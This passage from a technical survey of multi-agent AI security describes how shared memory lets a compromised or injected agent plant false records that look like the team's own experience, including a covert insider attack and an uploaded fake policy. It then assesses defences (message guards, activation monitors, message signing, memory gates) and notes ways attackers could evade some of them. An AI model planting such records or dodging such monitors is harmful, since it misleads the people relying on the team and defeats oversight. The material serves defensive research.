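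*Hidden in Memory* describes false memories that lie dormant in a single assistant and return in later conversations, so persistence does not require a shared database. Sharing lets a dormant record also affect agents that were not involved in the original attack, including any the firm adds later.

### Paths outside the message topology

Two agents in the supplier team, the researcher and the analyst, can write to the database, and all six can read it. Each writer can therefore influence the other five agents through the database, which makes ten possible paths of influence. Cutting the message link between the researcher and the analyst removes none of these paths.

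A shared vector database undermines defences that depend on an agent's position in the network. In a star network, an honest central agent can inspect everything that one outer agent tells another. If the outer agents share a database, a compromised agent can use it to reach the others without going through the central agent.

Limits on the number of bad neighbours also stop working when agents share a database. In the two-way chain of nine agents described earlier, five bad agents were spread out so that each good agent had only one bad neighbour. If all nine could write to one database, every good agent would read the work of all five bad ones.

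Restricting write permissions leaves an attacker fewer paths into the database, but a list of which agents have them can miss indirect ones. The supplier team's coder, for example, cannot write to the database, but it can send a false calculation to the analyst, which may save it there. The coder's claim then reaches every reader under the analyst's name.

### One agent's claim becomes team knowledge

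When the researcher sends the analyst a message, the analyst knows who sent it and can treat it as one agent's claim. A record in the shared database can lose that information in several ways.

An agent that summarises a text may remove the record of its source. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a catalogue of risks, gives the example of a legal document that one agent retrieves with its source attached. Another agent summarises the document and drops the citations, so the agent that makes the decision cannot trace the text.

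The database's logs may not show which agent wrote a record. Nguyen and colleagues point out that teams often give all their agents one API key, the credential that lets a program use the database. The access log then attributes every operation to that key.

Storing a claim can also make it sound more certain, because many memory systems condense conversations into short facts. For example, "One website gives 10 days, but I could not confirm it" might become "Supplier A delivers in 10 days". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that a single wrong memory of this kind spread through a whole chain of later steps with all five models tested. The same failure can happen without an attacker when a cautious remark that was once true goes out of date.

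Even if the system records the source of each memory, the agent may not use that information properly. According to Dash and colleagues, a model that receives text from several sources in one context cannot reliably tell which passage came from which source. *Manufactured Confidence* concludes that agents respond to a memory's confident wording, not its source. If so, recording the source would help human investigators more than it would help the agents.

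### Planting a record while giving the right answer

Ahn and Chang tested how much more influence a claim has when it comes back to the team as the team's own experience. Their attack, MIMPA, uses the insider described earlier, which has no direct access to the memory.

Three agents debated each question for two rounds, then chose an answer by majority vote. Each test had ten questions followed by a target question, for which the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. The attacker could plant a false note during up to three of the first ten questions, and it chose the ones most similar to the target question.

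To plant a note, the attacker answered the current question correctly and added the note to its reply. The note described the target question and presented a false claim as a correction to earlier guidance. It limited the correction to that one question, which kept it from disturbing the current answer. In the basic memory system, the team stored the full record of every question it answered correctly, so the note usually went into memory along with a correct answer. When the target question arrived, all three agents received the three most similar records, and the attacker urged the others to apply the correction.

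The attacker targeted 100 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests reasoning across 14 disciplines, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and MedMCQA is drawn from medical entrance exams. The success rate is the share of questions, among those the team answered correctly without an attack, for which the team switched to the attacker's chosen answer.

| Success rate with gpt-5.4-nano | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
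|---|---|---|---|
| Basic memory: poisoned record, attacker present | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Basic memory: poisoned record, attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Basic memory: same claim made directly | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| G-Memory: poisoned record, attacker present | 22.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |
| G-Memory: poisoned record, attacker absent | 9.9% | 13.9% | 18.4% |
| G-Memory: same claim made directly | 2.5% | 25.3% | 10.5% |

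With basic memory, the false claim was four to nine times as successful when it came from a stored record as when the attacker made it during the debate. The attacker had a vote in both cases, so voting does not explain the difference.

The attack still worked when an honest agent replaced the attacker for the target question, but its success rates were lower. This was partly because the attacker no longer supplied one of the votes needed for a majority, so the record had to mislead two honest agents instead of one.

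The attack was considerably weaker against G-Memory, an existing system that organises past work more selectively and supplies one past record with three general lessons. On TruthfulQA, a poisoned record with the attacker absent was less effective than the direct claim (13.9% against 25.3%). Shared memory therefore does not always make a false claim more persuasive than an agent arguing for it directly.

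The rates below show at which stages of the attack G-Memory helped. Each rate counts only the cases that passed the previous stage, so their product is the success rate in the previous table, apart from rounding. For MMLU-Pro with basic memory, 0.988 × 0.866 × 0.380 = 0.325.

| Stage of the attack | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic memory: record stored | 98.8% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
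| Basic memory: record retrieved | 86.6% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| Basic memory: wrong answer produced | 38.0% | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| G-Memory: record stored | 95.1% | 98.7% | 94.7% |
| G-Memory: record retrieved | 55.8% | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| G-Memory: wrong answer produced | 41.9% | 67.5% | 71.4% |

The attack almost never failed at the storage step, because the attacker helped the team succeed. Most of G-Memory's protection came from the retrieval step, which is unsurprising because G-Memory supplies one past record instead of three.

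Ahn and Chang then gave the transcripts to an auditor that used the larger gpt-5.4-mini and looked for agents that seemed to be undermining the team. An attack counted as successful only if the auditor flagged neither the target question nor any of the three questions chosen for planting. With basic memory, the success rate fell to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro, 45.8% on TruthfulQA and 67.2% on MedMCQA. With G-Memory, it fell to 7.4%, 17.7% and 27.6%.

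The auditor performed worst on medical claims, which it could not check from the transcript alone. With basic memory, it flagged a planting transcript in only 3.0% of the MedMCQA series. These results assume that someone acts on every warning. The auditor worked after the event and did not block storage or retrieval, so a warning about the target question came after the team had given the wrong answer.

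The results for a second model, Gemma4-31B, were more worrying. Teams built on it resisted direct claims better than those built on gpt-5.4-nano, with attack success rates of 2.4%, 2.1% and 7.6%. But when basic memory was poisoned and the attacker was present, the rates were 87.8%, 92.6% and 89.9%. This suggests that an agent may trust its team's records even if it is hard to persuade in conversation.

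Measurements of Gemma's confidence support this reading. Honest agents that had read a poisoned record assigned an average probability of 0.61 to the wrong answer before hearing from the attacker. When the attacker instead made the claim directly, the probability was only 0.03 after the agents heard it.

The test favoured the attacker in several ways. The attacker knew the whole series of questions in advance, which would be unusual outside an experiment. The memory started empty and held records of at most ten questions, and the attacker could poison three of them. Three chosen at random would have included at least one of the target's three closest matches 70.8% of the time. A database with thousands of records would be harder to poison this way.

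The prompt also described each stored record to honest agents as coming from a "verified successful outcome". The team's answer had been verified, but nobody had verified the other statements in the record. A more cautious description might have reduced the effect.

The results come from single runs of multiple-choice questions, and each gpt-5.4-nano percentage is based on 67 to 83 questions. TruthfulQA offers only two answers, so any new mistake counted as a success for the attacker, whatever caused it. The large gap between stored and direct claims with basic memory is still good evidence that a claim is more persuasive when presented as past experience. It is much less clear how often an attacker could achieve this in a working business.

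### Feedback from influenced agents

The single-agent tests showed that a poisoned record can produce copies. In a shared database, different agents may write the copies. If the analyst saves a supplier comparison that uses the false delivery time, two agents appear to support the claim. Ge describes this as a positive-feedback loop that could spread across a team, but does not measure it.

Copies of the record can add only a limited number of exposures. In the illustrative month, the five other agents make 5 × 20 × 0.02 × 30 = 60 queries on the subject, and the original record already appears in the results of 48 of them. If the copies match only those 60 queries, they can raise the number of times an agent sees the claim from 48 to at most 60, however many copies there are.

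Copies can still help the attacker in other ways. The analyst's comparison may also match queries about other suppliers, and three similar records could fill all three places in the results and exclude the correct figure.

MIMPA provides little evidence about feedback because the basic memory stored only correct answers. A successful attack on the target question therefore could not have added its wrong answer to the memory. The correctness check relied on an answer key, which a team preparing supplier briefings would not have.

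### An uploaded document that returns as policy

Some attackers can reach a shared database without compromising any agent. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can upload one document through an ordinary form. This upload permission, which many employees hold, gives the attacker part of grade 5 in the grades of control used earlier, the ability to add records directly.

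The test used a team of three agents, which retrieved data policies, summarised them and wrote a report. All three searched the same database, which held 90 genuine documents, and each search returned the top three documents. The attacker's document looked like a company policy and led the agents to include information that the real rules prohibited, such as customer or patient identifiers.

Ahad and colleagues call the process a trust laundering chain, and it has four steps:

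1. The attacker uploads the document, and the safety filters pass it.
2. The database stores it without recording that it came from outside.
3. Later searches return it alongside genuine policies.
4. The agents treat it as policy and comply.

The document contains no obvious attack, and a classifier trained to detect memory poisoning flagged none of the 70 test documents. With the main model, gpt-oss-20b, the agents' written reasoning cited the false policy as an authority in 59 of the 65 cases that met the study's criteria.

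Across those 65 documents, the average rise in prohibited outputs ranged from 51 to 69 percentage points, depending on which of five small open models the agents used. With gpt-oss-20b, about a third of the documents affected all three agents.

The researchers then tracked 14 of the more effective documents over 20 sessions, saving the agents' outputs to the database after each. By the fifth session, the share of outputs that obeyed the real policy had fallen to 19.3% of its starting level, and it was the same at the twentieth. In databases without a false policy, compliance rose slightly.

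This shows that the attack lasts, but it does not isolate the effect of feedback. That would require a comparison with a poisoned database that did not save the agents' outputs. The study's amplification factor averaged 0.979 after ten sessions, and a value above 1 would indicate amplification. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, because in 58.9% of cases a single agent already broke the policy every time. The result neither confirms nor rules out a feedback loop.

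The size of the harm is also uncertain. A text search found the prohibited field in 19.5% of outputs, whereas a language model acting as judge found it in 87.7%. The researchers attribute the gap to the many outputs that conveyed the identifier without using its name. Even if they are right, most of the reported harm depends on one model's judgement.

The misattribution gap in the title is the tendency to blame the model for a fault that lies in its memory. A firm that finds customer identifiers in its reports may retrain the model, but the false policy stays in the database and the problem returns.

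Ahad and colleagues tested three automated methods of finding an attack's cause on 64 confirmed attacks. One method attributed every attack to the model, which is the result they emphasise. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that these methods are unreliable for attacks on memory.

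The paper also offers a proof that no audit of the model alone can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. This limit does not apply to an investigator who can change the memory. When the researchers removed documents one at a time and reran the team, they found the cause in 21 of the 24 cases where they could reproduce the violation.

### When the database adds little reach

A shared database extends an attacker's reach only to other agents that retrieve the poisoned record and rely on it. Fewer agents may do so if the record is relevant to few of their queries, if they use separate namespaces, or if they can work out the answer themselves.

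A record about one supplier's delivery times should seldom appear in searches about anything else. A false policy on how to write briefings could affect far more work, but only if it matches many kinds of query. Ahad and colleagues rewrote five of their documents in five ways each so that fewer kinds of query would retrieve them. In 11 of the 25 versions, the narrower retrieval also ended the attack, and no version still worked once its coverage fell below their threshold. But they acknowledge that an attacker could upload several narrow documents, each aimed at a different agent.

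Retrieving only relevant records protects a team less when its agents do similar work. Five agents that handle customer complaints will ask much the same questions, so one record from an attacker could match them all.

**Separate namespaces.** A namespace is a section of a database that a search can be limited to. If only the researcher and the analyst shared a namespace, a false record would reach one other agent instead of five, and the illustrative 48 exposures would fall to 9.6. If every agent had its own, the record would reach no other agent directly, but the researcher would still retrieve it and could repeat the claim in messages to the analyst.

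This protection depends on who enforces the boundary. If all the agents hold the same API key and the software relies on each agent to use only its own namespace, an attacker who obtains the key can write to any namespace. Promotion can also carry a record across the boundary. Separation also has a drawback, because the writer can no longer find the genuine delivery times that the researcher has collected.

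In the MIMPA tests with gpt-5.4-nano and basic memory, a retrieved record produced the wrong answer 38.0% of the time on MMLU-Pro, compared with more than 80% on the other two benchmarks. Ahn and Chang suggest that agents resisted because they could work out many of the MMLU-Pro answers themselves. But the attack succeeded on 87.8% of MMLU-Pro questions with Gemma4-31B, which ran with extended reasoning switched off.

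Agents sometimes followed a stored correction even after working out the right answer themselves. In one MMLU-Pro example, a gpt-5.4-nano agent correctly calculated a discounted price of $4,210.78 but then chose $4,738.42 because the stored correction matched the question.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu, 2026) found a similar problem with outdated notes, even though a reliable tool always held the correct value. Larger models resisted a plain outdated note, but a note worded to seem recent harmed them most. A supplier's contract would therefore protect the team only if the agents consulted it and gave it priority over the database.

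Sharing also helps defenders. A single correction from an honest agent can reach the same five readers as the false record and persist just as long. But the false record stays in the database, so both may appear in the top three results, and the reading agent must then decide which to believe. Deleting the false record is safer, if someone can find it and any copies.

### Whether database replicas add readers

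Large databases often keep copies of their data on several computers, called nodes, so that the service continues if one fails. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this replication can amplify poisoning, because corrupted data on one node spreads to the others. They say compromising one node affects two to three nodes.

Those extra nodes hold copies of the database and add no queries. The supplier team's five other agents still make 100 queries a day in total, and a single node answers each one. The illustrative record therefore produces 48 exposures whether there is one node or three.

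Replication does matter if an attacker alters the files on one node directly. Suppose three nodes share the queries equally. If the change stays on one node, it affects about a third of the queries, or 16 of the 48 exposures in the example. If replication copies the change to all three nodes, the total is 48, the same as for a database with a single node.

If the firm opens an office abroad and gives its new agents a local copy of the database, the attacker's record may reach them too. Any increase in readers comes from adding those agents, and it would be the same if they queried the original node.

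Replicas also differ from duplicate records in one collection. A search normally returns one version of a record no matter how many nodes hold it, but duplicates with separate entries can take up several places in the results. An attacker therefore needs duplicates to crowd out a correct delivery time.

Two of the catalogue's other entries on poisoning vector databases are a poor fit for an attacker with one compromised agent. They involve changing the settings used to build the search index or editing the database's storage files. Both require control of the database or its host, which the researcher agent would not normally have.

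Nguyen and colleagues describe agents that use different embedding models with the same database. In their example, one agent stores lists of 3,072 numbers and another searches with lists of 4,096, which they say would produce unreliable rankings. Cosine similarity cannot compare lists of different lengths, so the search should fail outright unless the software pads or shortens them. Two different models that produce lists of the same length are a more plausible source of bad rankings.

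These entries are best read as possibilities to check, since they come from about 1,700 candidate threats that a language model generated from a description of multi-agent systems and an expert then reviewed. The most practical warning about replication is that the false record can return after it has been deleted, if the firm restores an old backup. A deletion made through the database normally spreads to every node, just as the original write did, but it does not change old backups.

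## Defences and what each takes for granted about the attacker

A defender can monitor the messages between agents, check each agent's inputs and outputs, control what goes into memory, or have the agents share less. Each defence works only if the attacker stays within certain limits, which designers don't always state. For example, monitoring messages works only if the harm travels in messages.

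### Guards on the message graph

Wang and colleagues designed G-Safeguard to find suspicious agents at the end of each round and silence them in the next. It works in three steps:

1. The guard converts each agent's replies, and the messages between agents, into embeddings.
2. A graph neural network, a model that adjusts each agent's numbers according to its neighbours and the messages they exchange, gives every agent a probability of being under attack.
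3. The guard deletes the outgoing links of every agent it flags. A flagged agent still receives messages, but the others no longer hear from it.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations between agents in teams built on GPT-4o-mini, where the researchers knew which agents were attackers. They then tested it on teams built on five models in four topologies. The figures below show the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly, averaged over those 20 combinations.

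| Attack | Opening round | After three rounds, no guard | After three rounds, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, commonsense questions | 26.5% | 51.3% | 29.9% |
| System prompt, exam questions (MMLU) | 15.6% | 37.4% | 15.4% |
| Tools | 16.6% | 37.7% | 25.0% |
| Memory | 9.9% | 31.9% | 16.9% |

Against prompt attacks, the guard kept the error rate close to its starting level. It did less well against tool attacks, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku it raised the error rate in all four topologies, including from 20.8% to 29.2% in the chain. This may be because the guard silenced honest agents whose replies would have helped the others.

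The paper reports an average reduction of 16.27 percentage points for memory attacks, but that average includes a fall from 18.13% to 9.95% that is misprinted as 33.58 points instead of 8.18. The corrected average is 15.0 points.

The guard also worked on teams larger than the eight-agent ones it was trained on, cutting the rate in a team of 65 agents from 50.8% to 11.5% after three rounds. But it can act only after some conversation has taken place, so an attacker who needs just one message will already have succeeded. It also depends on labelled examples and may miss an attack that reads differently from all of them.

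INFA-Guard, from Zhou and colleagues, builds on this design by treating attacking agents and infected agents differently. It tracks how each agent's replies change between rounds, because an infected agent starts out honest, and estimates both the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It then replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and uses a language model to remove hostile content from infected agents' replies. All the links between agents stay in place.

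In random topologies with GPT-4o-mini, the share of bad agents after three rounds was:

| Attack | No guard | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, commonsense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

In Zhou and colleagues' results, the guard AgentSafe allowed 0.3% of tool attacks on teams built on Qwen3-235B and INFA-Guard allowed 3.7%, although the paper reports that INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every test.

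Replacing an agent with a copy of another works best when the agents are interchangeable, because the copy includes the other agent's role, memory and tools. Replacing the supplier team's researcher with a copy of the reviewer would leave the team with two reviewers and no researcher. If the reviewer's memory already contained a false delivery time, the copy's memory would contain it too.

INFA-Guard also assumes that infection always arrives from a neighbour. If an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours looks suspicious, the guard either clears the agent or marks a neighbour as suspicious. This rule makes sense when agents influence one another only through messages. But if the supplier team's writer picks up a false record from the shared database, the guard might clear the writer or flag the uninvolved analyst.

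### Reading an agent's internal state

Both guards assess the text agents write, which an attacker can make look ordinary. They are also designed for teams that work in rounds, although agents in many real systems start work whenever a task is ready. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) presents a detector that avoids both problems by reading activations, the numbers a language model computes internally while it produces text.

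The detector, AcMAS, takes the activations from the model's last layer as the agent finishes a reply. It compares them with a prototype, μ, which is the average from runs that the defender knows to be clean. The divergence of agent i is

δ_i = 1 − cos(h_i, μ)

where h_i is the agent's list of activations. The detector flags the agent if δ_i exceeds 0.12. It then regenerates the reply with the activations moved towards the prototype:

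h_i + λ_i (μ − h_i), where λ_i = (δ_i − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12)

with λ_i limited to the range from 0 to 1. An agent with a cosine similarity of 0.80 has a divergence of 0.20, so the correction moves it about 35% of the way to the prototype.

Xu and colleagues measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged agents that really were compromised with the share of compromised agents that the detector flagged. A perfect score is 1. Over five test sets, AcMAS averaged 0.94 when agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when they did not. G-Safeguard averaged 0.71 and 0.43. (The paper's abstract gives the lower figure as 0.38, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

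In a question-answering team of five specialists, cutting off suspects with G-Safeguard reduced the share of tasks for which the team produced an answer, right or wrong, from 96% to 68%. With AcMAS, which applies a correction instead, the share stayed at 96%. Across the five test sets, attacks succeeded in 85% to 91% of cases without a defence and in 2% to 5% with AcMAS.

These results are strong, but the false alarms would be noticeable. AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest agents. At a 5% rate, with independent errors, a healthy team of six would have at least one false alarm in about 26% of rounds. A false alarm does less harm than under G-Safeguard, because AcMAS adjusts the agent's reply instead of cutting the agent off.

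The defender must be able to read the model's activations, which rules out models available only through an online service. The defender also needs clean runs from similar tasks, although about 50 were enough in the tests. Xu and colleagues leave open whether the detector would catch an attacker who shifts an agent's activations gradually. When a team works in rounds, the detector updates its prototype from agents it has classified as normal, so a slow enough change could be absorbed into the prototype.

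### Why stored records survive a cut link

Disconnecting an agent does not remove the records it has already saved. If G-Safeguard cut the researcher's link to the analyst, the writer could still retrieve the researcher's false delivery time from the database. The graph these guards examine contains no memory links, so they cannot cut the writer's access to that record. A guard might detect the writer's odd reply and stop it from spreading by message, but the next agent to run the same search would get the same record.

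Xiong and colleagues tested message guards against stored poison in teams of eight agents, three of which were attackers. They counted a task as defended if at least half of the honest agents' final answers were correct. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the guards made essentially no difference to teams built on Gemma-4-31B, which defended 24.1% of tasks without a guard, 24.0% with G-Safeguard and 24.2% with INFA-Guard.

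The guards did help teams built on Qwen3.5-122B. On AppWorld, G-Safeguard raised the rate from 42.5% to 53.3% and INFA-Guard raised it to 48.6%. On exam questions, both raised it from 46.7% to about 85%. Even when an attack starts in memory, agents may repeat the poisoned content to one another, and a message guard can interrupt that part of its spread. These tests used Xiong and colleagues' adaptations of the guards, and their version of INFA-Guard lacked some of the original's components, so the results may understate what the original guards can do.

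### Controls at agent boundaries

A defender can also check everything that crosses an agent's boundary, including user requests, tool outputs and messages from other agents. Paul and Nandy tested this on six agents that analyse financial documents: an orchestrator and specialists in retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They listed 14 ways to get hostile instructions into the team and wrote 50 attack texts, or payloads, for each.

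| Where the attack enters | Methods and success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Overriding instructions (22%), posing as a system message (18%), changing the task midway (16%) | 19% |
| Tool outputs | Retrieved documents (48%), replies from outside services (44%), tool descriptions (42%), altered output formats (38%) | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Instructions in a reply (36%), imitation of system messages (34%), overlong replies that push out the system prompt (28%), redirected subtasks (26%) | 31% |
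| The orchestrator's decisions | Sending work to the wrong agent (32%), corrupting the combined result (28%), preventing the job from ending (24%) | 28% |

The attacks had an overall success rate of 31.2%, even though every agent had instructions to refuse unauthorised requests. An attack counted as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted scope. Paul and Nandy ran each attack on three models and reported the highest of the three rates, so a team of agents built on any one of those models might have resisted the attacks better.

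They then added four defences that do not rely on the agents' judgement:

- **Message signing.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed to it. The receiving agent sets aside unsigned messages.
- **Sanitising.** A filter at every agent's boundary checks the format and length of each message, and a small classifier looks for instructions hidden among data.
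- **Limited tool access.** Each agent can use only the tools its role requires, and the infrastructure enforces this instead of the prompt.
- **Anomaly detection.** A separate monitor looks for unusual recipients, volumes or sequences of messages.

| Success rate with | User input | Tool outputs | Messages | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
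| Message signing added | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising added | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tool access added | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection added | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four added | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

With all four defences, Paul and Nandy report an overall attack success rate of 4.2%. But the four rates in the last row average 3.2% when weighted by the number of methods in each category, and the paper does not explain the difference. Either figure is a large improvement on 31.2%.

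Signing and sanitising added only 225 milliseconds to a job with 15 messages, or 4.7% of its running time. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If those errors were independent, about 30% of 15-message jobs would have at least one false alarm.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now well out of date, so the starting rates are weak evidence about current systems. The fixed payloads are a more lasting problem, because Paul and Nandy refined them to get past the prompt instructions but not to get past the four defences. A real attacker could keep rewording a hostile document until it got past the classifier, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that such an attacker might do better.

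Of these defences, limiting tool access probably depends least on the wording of the attacker's payloads, because no wording can give an agent a permission it doesn't have. In the tests, it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. It cannot stop an agent from misusing the tools its role allows, as when the supplier team's researcher emails one supplier's prices to another.

### What a signature proves

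In Paul and Nandy's study, message signing cut the success rate of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%. They correctly explain that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature, but a compromised agent can still sign malicious messages as itself.

To sign a message, an agent's software combines the text with a secret key that no other agent holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the message came from that agent and that nobody has altered it since, but they can't tell from the signature why the agent wrote it.

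Suppose text on a supplier's web page causes the researcher to tell the analyst that competing suppliers have gone out of business. The researcher's software signs the message as usual. The analyst verifies the signature and, if anything, has more reason to believe the claim. The same would happen if an attacker had rewritten the researcher's system prompt.

Paul and Nandy's attacker controls no agents, yet they describe their most successful message attack as one in which a compromised agent puts instructions in its own reply, which would carry a valid signature. The reported drop makes sense if the test inserted hostile messages from outside the agents, or if the receiving agents rejected messages whose recorded history included untrusted content. Rejecting messages because of their history would be a provenance check, and the signature would only protect the record.

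The reported 2.8% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. According to the paper, signing prevents three of the four message attacks but not overlong replies, which succeeded 28% of the time. Even if the other three never succeeded, the average across the four would be 7%. The sanitiser's length limit is supposed to stop overlong replies, but sanitising alone left the success rate for message attacks at 31%.

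Signing is still useful because it stops an outsider from inserting messages into the channel and stops one agent from posing as another. It also helps after an attack, because a defender who knows that the researcher was compromised can find everything it signed. But it offers little protection against the attacker in this threat model, who sends messages through a genuine member of the team.

### Gates on memory

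MAPLE-Guard, the guard that Xiong and colleagues built for shared memory, checks a record at four points in its life:

- **Write.** When an agent saves a record, the guard can accept it, reject it, quarantine it or add a notice that it is unverified. It rejects text that appears to contain passwords or keys.
- **Retrieval.** When a search finds the record, the guard ranks it by relevance, past usefulness, trust and risk, and withholds it if the risk is too high.
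- **Promotion.** Before a private record becomes available to the whole team, it must meet a stricter standard.
- **Reuse.** Before another agent receives the record, the guard confirms that the agent may read it and that the record is not in quarantine.

The first three gates use a risk score from 0 to 1, a weighted sum of eight signals. The record's origin counts for 24% and its movement between agents for 20%. Most of the rest depends on wording, such as claims to be "verified" or instructions to choose a particular answer. The guard looks for fixed phrases and does not use a language model to assess the wording. A score of 0.50 can lead to quarantine at the write gate, 0.48 blocks retrieval and 0.34 blocks promotion.

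Applying these rules to the supplier team shows where the protection comes from. Suppose the researcher reads a false delivery time on a website and tries to save it as a plain statement. The external source gives it 0.85 for origin and 0.18 for movement, and an agent with average trust adds 0.5 on a signal that counts for only 2%. The score is

0.24 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.25

which is below all three limits. The record could therefore enter the researcher's private memory and come back in its searches. A separate rule at the promotion gate blocks anything from an external source, so the record would not reach the rest of the team. The same rule would also block a true delivery time from the same website, and somebody would have to verify such records before the team could share them.

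The guard also learns from results. After each task, it updates the usefulness of every record that the agents used:

new value = 0.8 × old value + 0.2 × R

where R is 1 if the team succeeded and −1 if it failed. A record valued at 0.65 drops to 0.32 after one failure. Trust falls by 0.05 after a failure and rises by 0.03 after a success. All the records used in a task share the credit, whether or not they helped, which could favour an attacker like MIMPA's, who helps the team succeed while planting a false note.

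Xiong and colleagues tested whether four gates are better than one by comparing the full guard with a version that acted only at retrieval. Both used the same risk score and feedback. The test ran Gemma-4-31B in four topologies on a simplified form of AppWorld in which agents select an action. The researchers measured the share of tasks defended and retrieval damage, which is the share of honest agents' final answers that both drew on poisoned memory and failed the task.

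| Version | Tasks defended | Retrieval damage |
|---|---|---|
| All four gates | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Retrieval gate only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All four gates, usefulness values never updated | 68.1% | 17.4% |
| All four gates, no feedback on correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

The full guard did better in every topology, but its advantage ranged from 7.3 points in a tree to 40.7 in a chain. Each figure comes from a single run of 200 tasks per topology, so the average is more dependable than the differences between topologies. In a separate test on long conversation histories, removing the promotion gate lowered the share of tasks defended the most, from 73.6% to 60.0%.

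The last row of the table matters most for anyone hoping to use the guard, because the feedback came from the benchmark's answer key. Without the key, the four gates did hardly better than the retrieval gate alone did with it. A team writing supplier briefings has no such key and might learn that a delivery time was wrong only when the goods arrive late. By then, many agents could have used the record.

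MAPLE-Guard also relies on the memory manager, the software that records who wrote each item and where it came from. An attacker who could alter those records could make a hostile website look like a trusted colleague. By default, MAPLE-Guard assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the guard. An attacker who knew its list of phrases could avoid them. Fixed rules can also fail by accident. Three of the guard's patterns never match because they contain capital letters, and the program converts text to lower case before searching it.

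MAPLE-Guard performed unevenly elsewhere. On a benchmark of tool attacks, with Gemma, it raised the share of tasks defended from 14.8% to 33.3%, while PIGuard, a detector of hostile instructions, reached 60.5% by screening retrieved text. Combining the two helped on the long conversation histories, where, again with Gemma, PIGuard defended 55.4% of tasks, MAPLE-Guard 42.3% and the combination 69.6%. In a stress test with 50 agents, MAPLE-Guard reduced retrieval damage only from 24.3% to 21.8%.

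The reuse gate works only when agents' requests to the team's memory go through a broker, a program between the agents and the memory store. In a team like the supplier team, where every agent searches the database directly, the gate never runs.

### Sharing less

Separate namespaces keep most agents from reading a poisoned record, even if nobody recognises it as poisoned, provided the database enforces the boundary. The supplier team could combine private notes for each agent with a common namespace that all six can read but only a human editor can change. A compromised researcher could then mislead the other agents only by message. However, agents would repeat one another's searches, and useful discoveries would not enter the common namespace until the editor added them. The arrangement also assumes that the editor checks records against an independent source. A busy editor who approved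 whatever looked plausible would put the false delivery time in the one namespace that every agent trusts.

Separation can also apply within a single job. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps outside text away from the agent that makes the decisions. Whenever the main agent needs a tool, it creates a temporary worker that reads the tool's output in a separate context. The worker returns only values in a set format, and an ordinary program checks the format before passing them on. A validator examines any request by a worker to use further tools.

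The design responds to the way hostile text stays in an agent's context, where text that arrives earlier can influence more decisions. In Wen and colleagues' tests on ordinary agents, attacks on tasks that took four tool calls succeeded 60.5% of the time when the hostile text arrived with the first call, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and never with the fourth.

AgentSys reduced the attack success rate to 0.78% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents handling untrusted data, and to 4.25% on the ASB benchmark. With isolation but no validator or other checks, 2.19% of attacks succeeded. Without attacks, AgentSys agents completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for ordinary agents. Shorter contexts may have helped, since the ordinary agents did much worse on long tasks than on short ones.

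In the supplier team, a worker could read the supplier's website and return only one number, the delivery time in days. This would block hostile instructions, such as one to omit competing suppliers, but it would not block a false delivery time, such as 10 days. A format that allowed free text would weaken the protection against instructions. With only a number, however, the main agent would miss any other information, such as a note that the delivery time applies only to small orders.

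AgentSys protects the context window of one main agent and its workers, but not a long-term database shared by several agents. A false value that passed the format check could still enter such a database and reach the whole team through it.

**Private knowledge retrieval** hides what an agent is looking for from whoever runs the database. The simplest method is for each agent to download the whole database and search it locally. Cryptographic methods can do this with less data transfer. Suppose two servers hold identical copies of four records, and the agent wants record 3. It asks one server for a mathematical combination of records 1 and 4, and the other for the same kind of combination of records 1, 3 and 4. Combining the replies cancels records 1 and 4 and leaves record 3. If the agent chooses the extra records at random and the servers don't share its requests with each other, neither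 learns which record it wanted.

Private retrieval hides from the database operator which record an agent requests. This protects against a dishonest operator, who could otherwise recognise a question about one supplier and give that agent a false answer while showing everyone else the true one. It does not protect against a false record already in the database, which agents retrieve like any other. It can also make cleanup harder, because a defender who discovers a poisoned record cannot learn from the database which agents retrieved it. The agents would have to keep their own logs, and a compromised agent's log is unreliable.

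The table sets out what each defence covers and how it fails.

| Defence | Route it covers | What it assumes | Failure case |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Messages from suspicious agents | Attacks resemble the training examples, and agents work in rounds | An agent retrieves a false record after its writer has lost its links |
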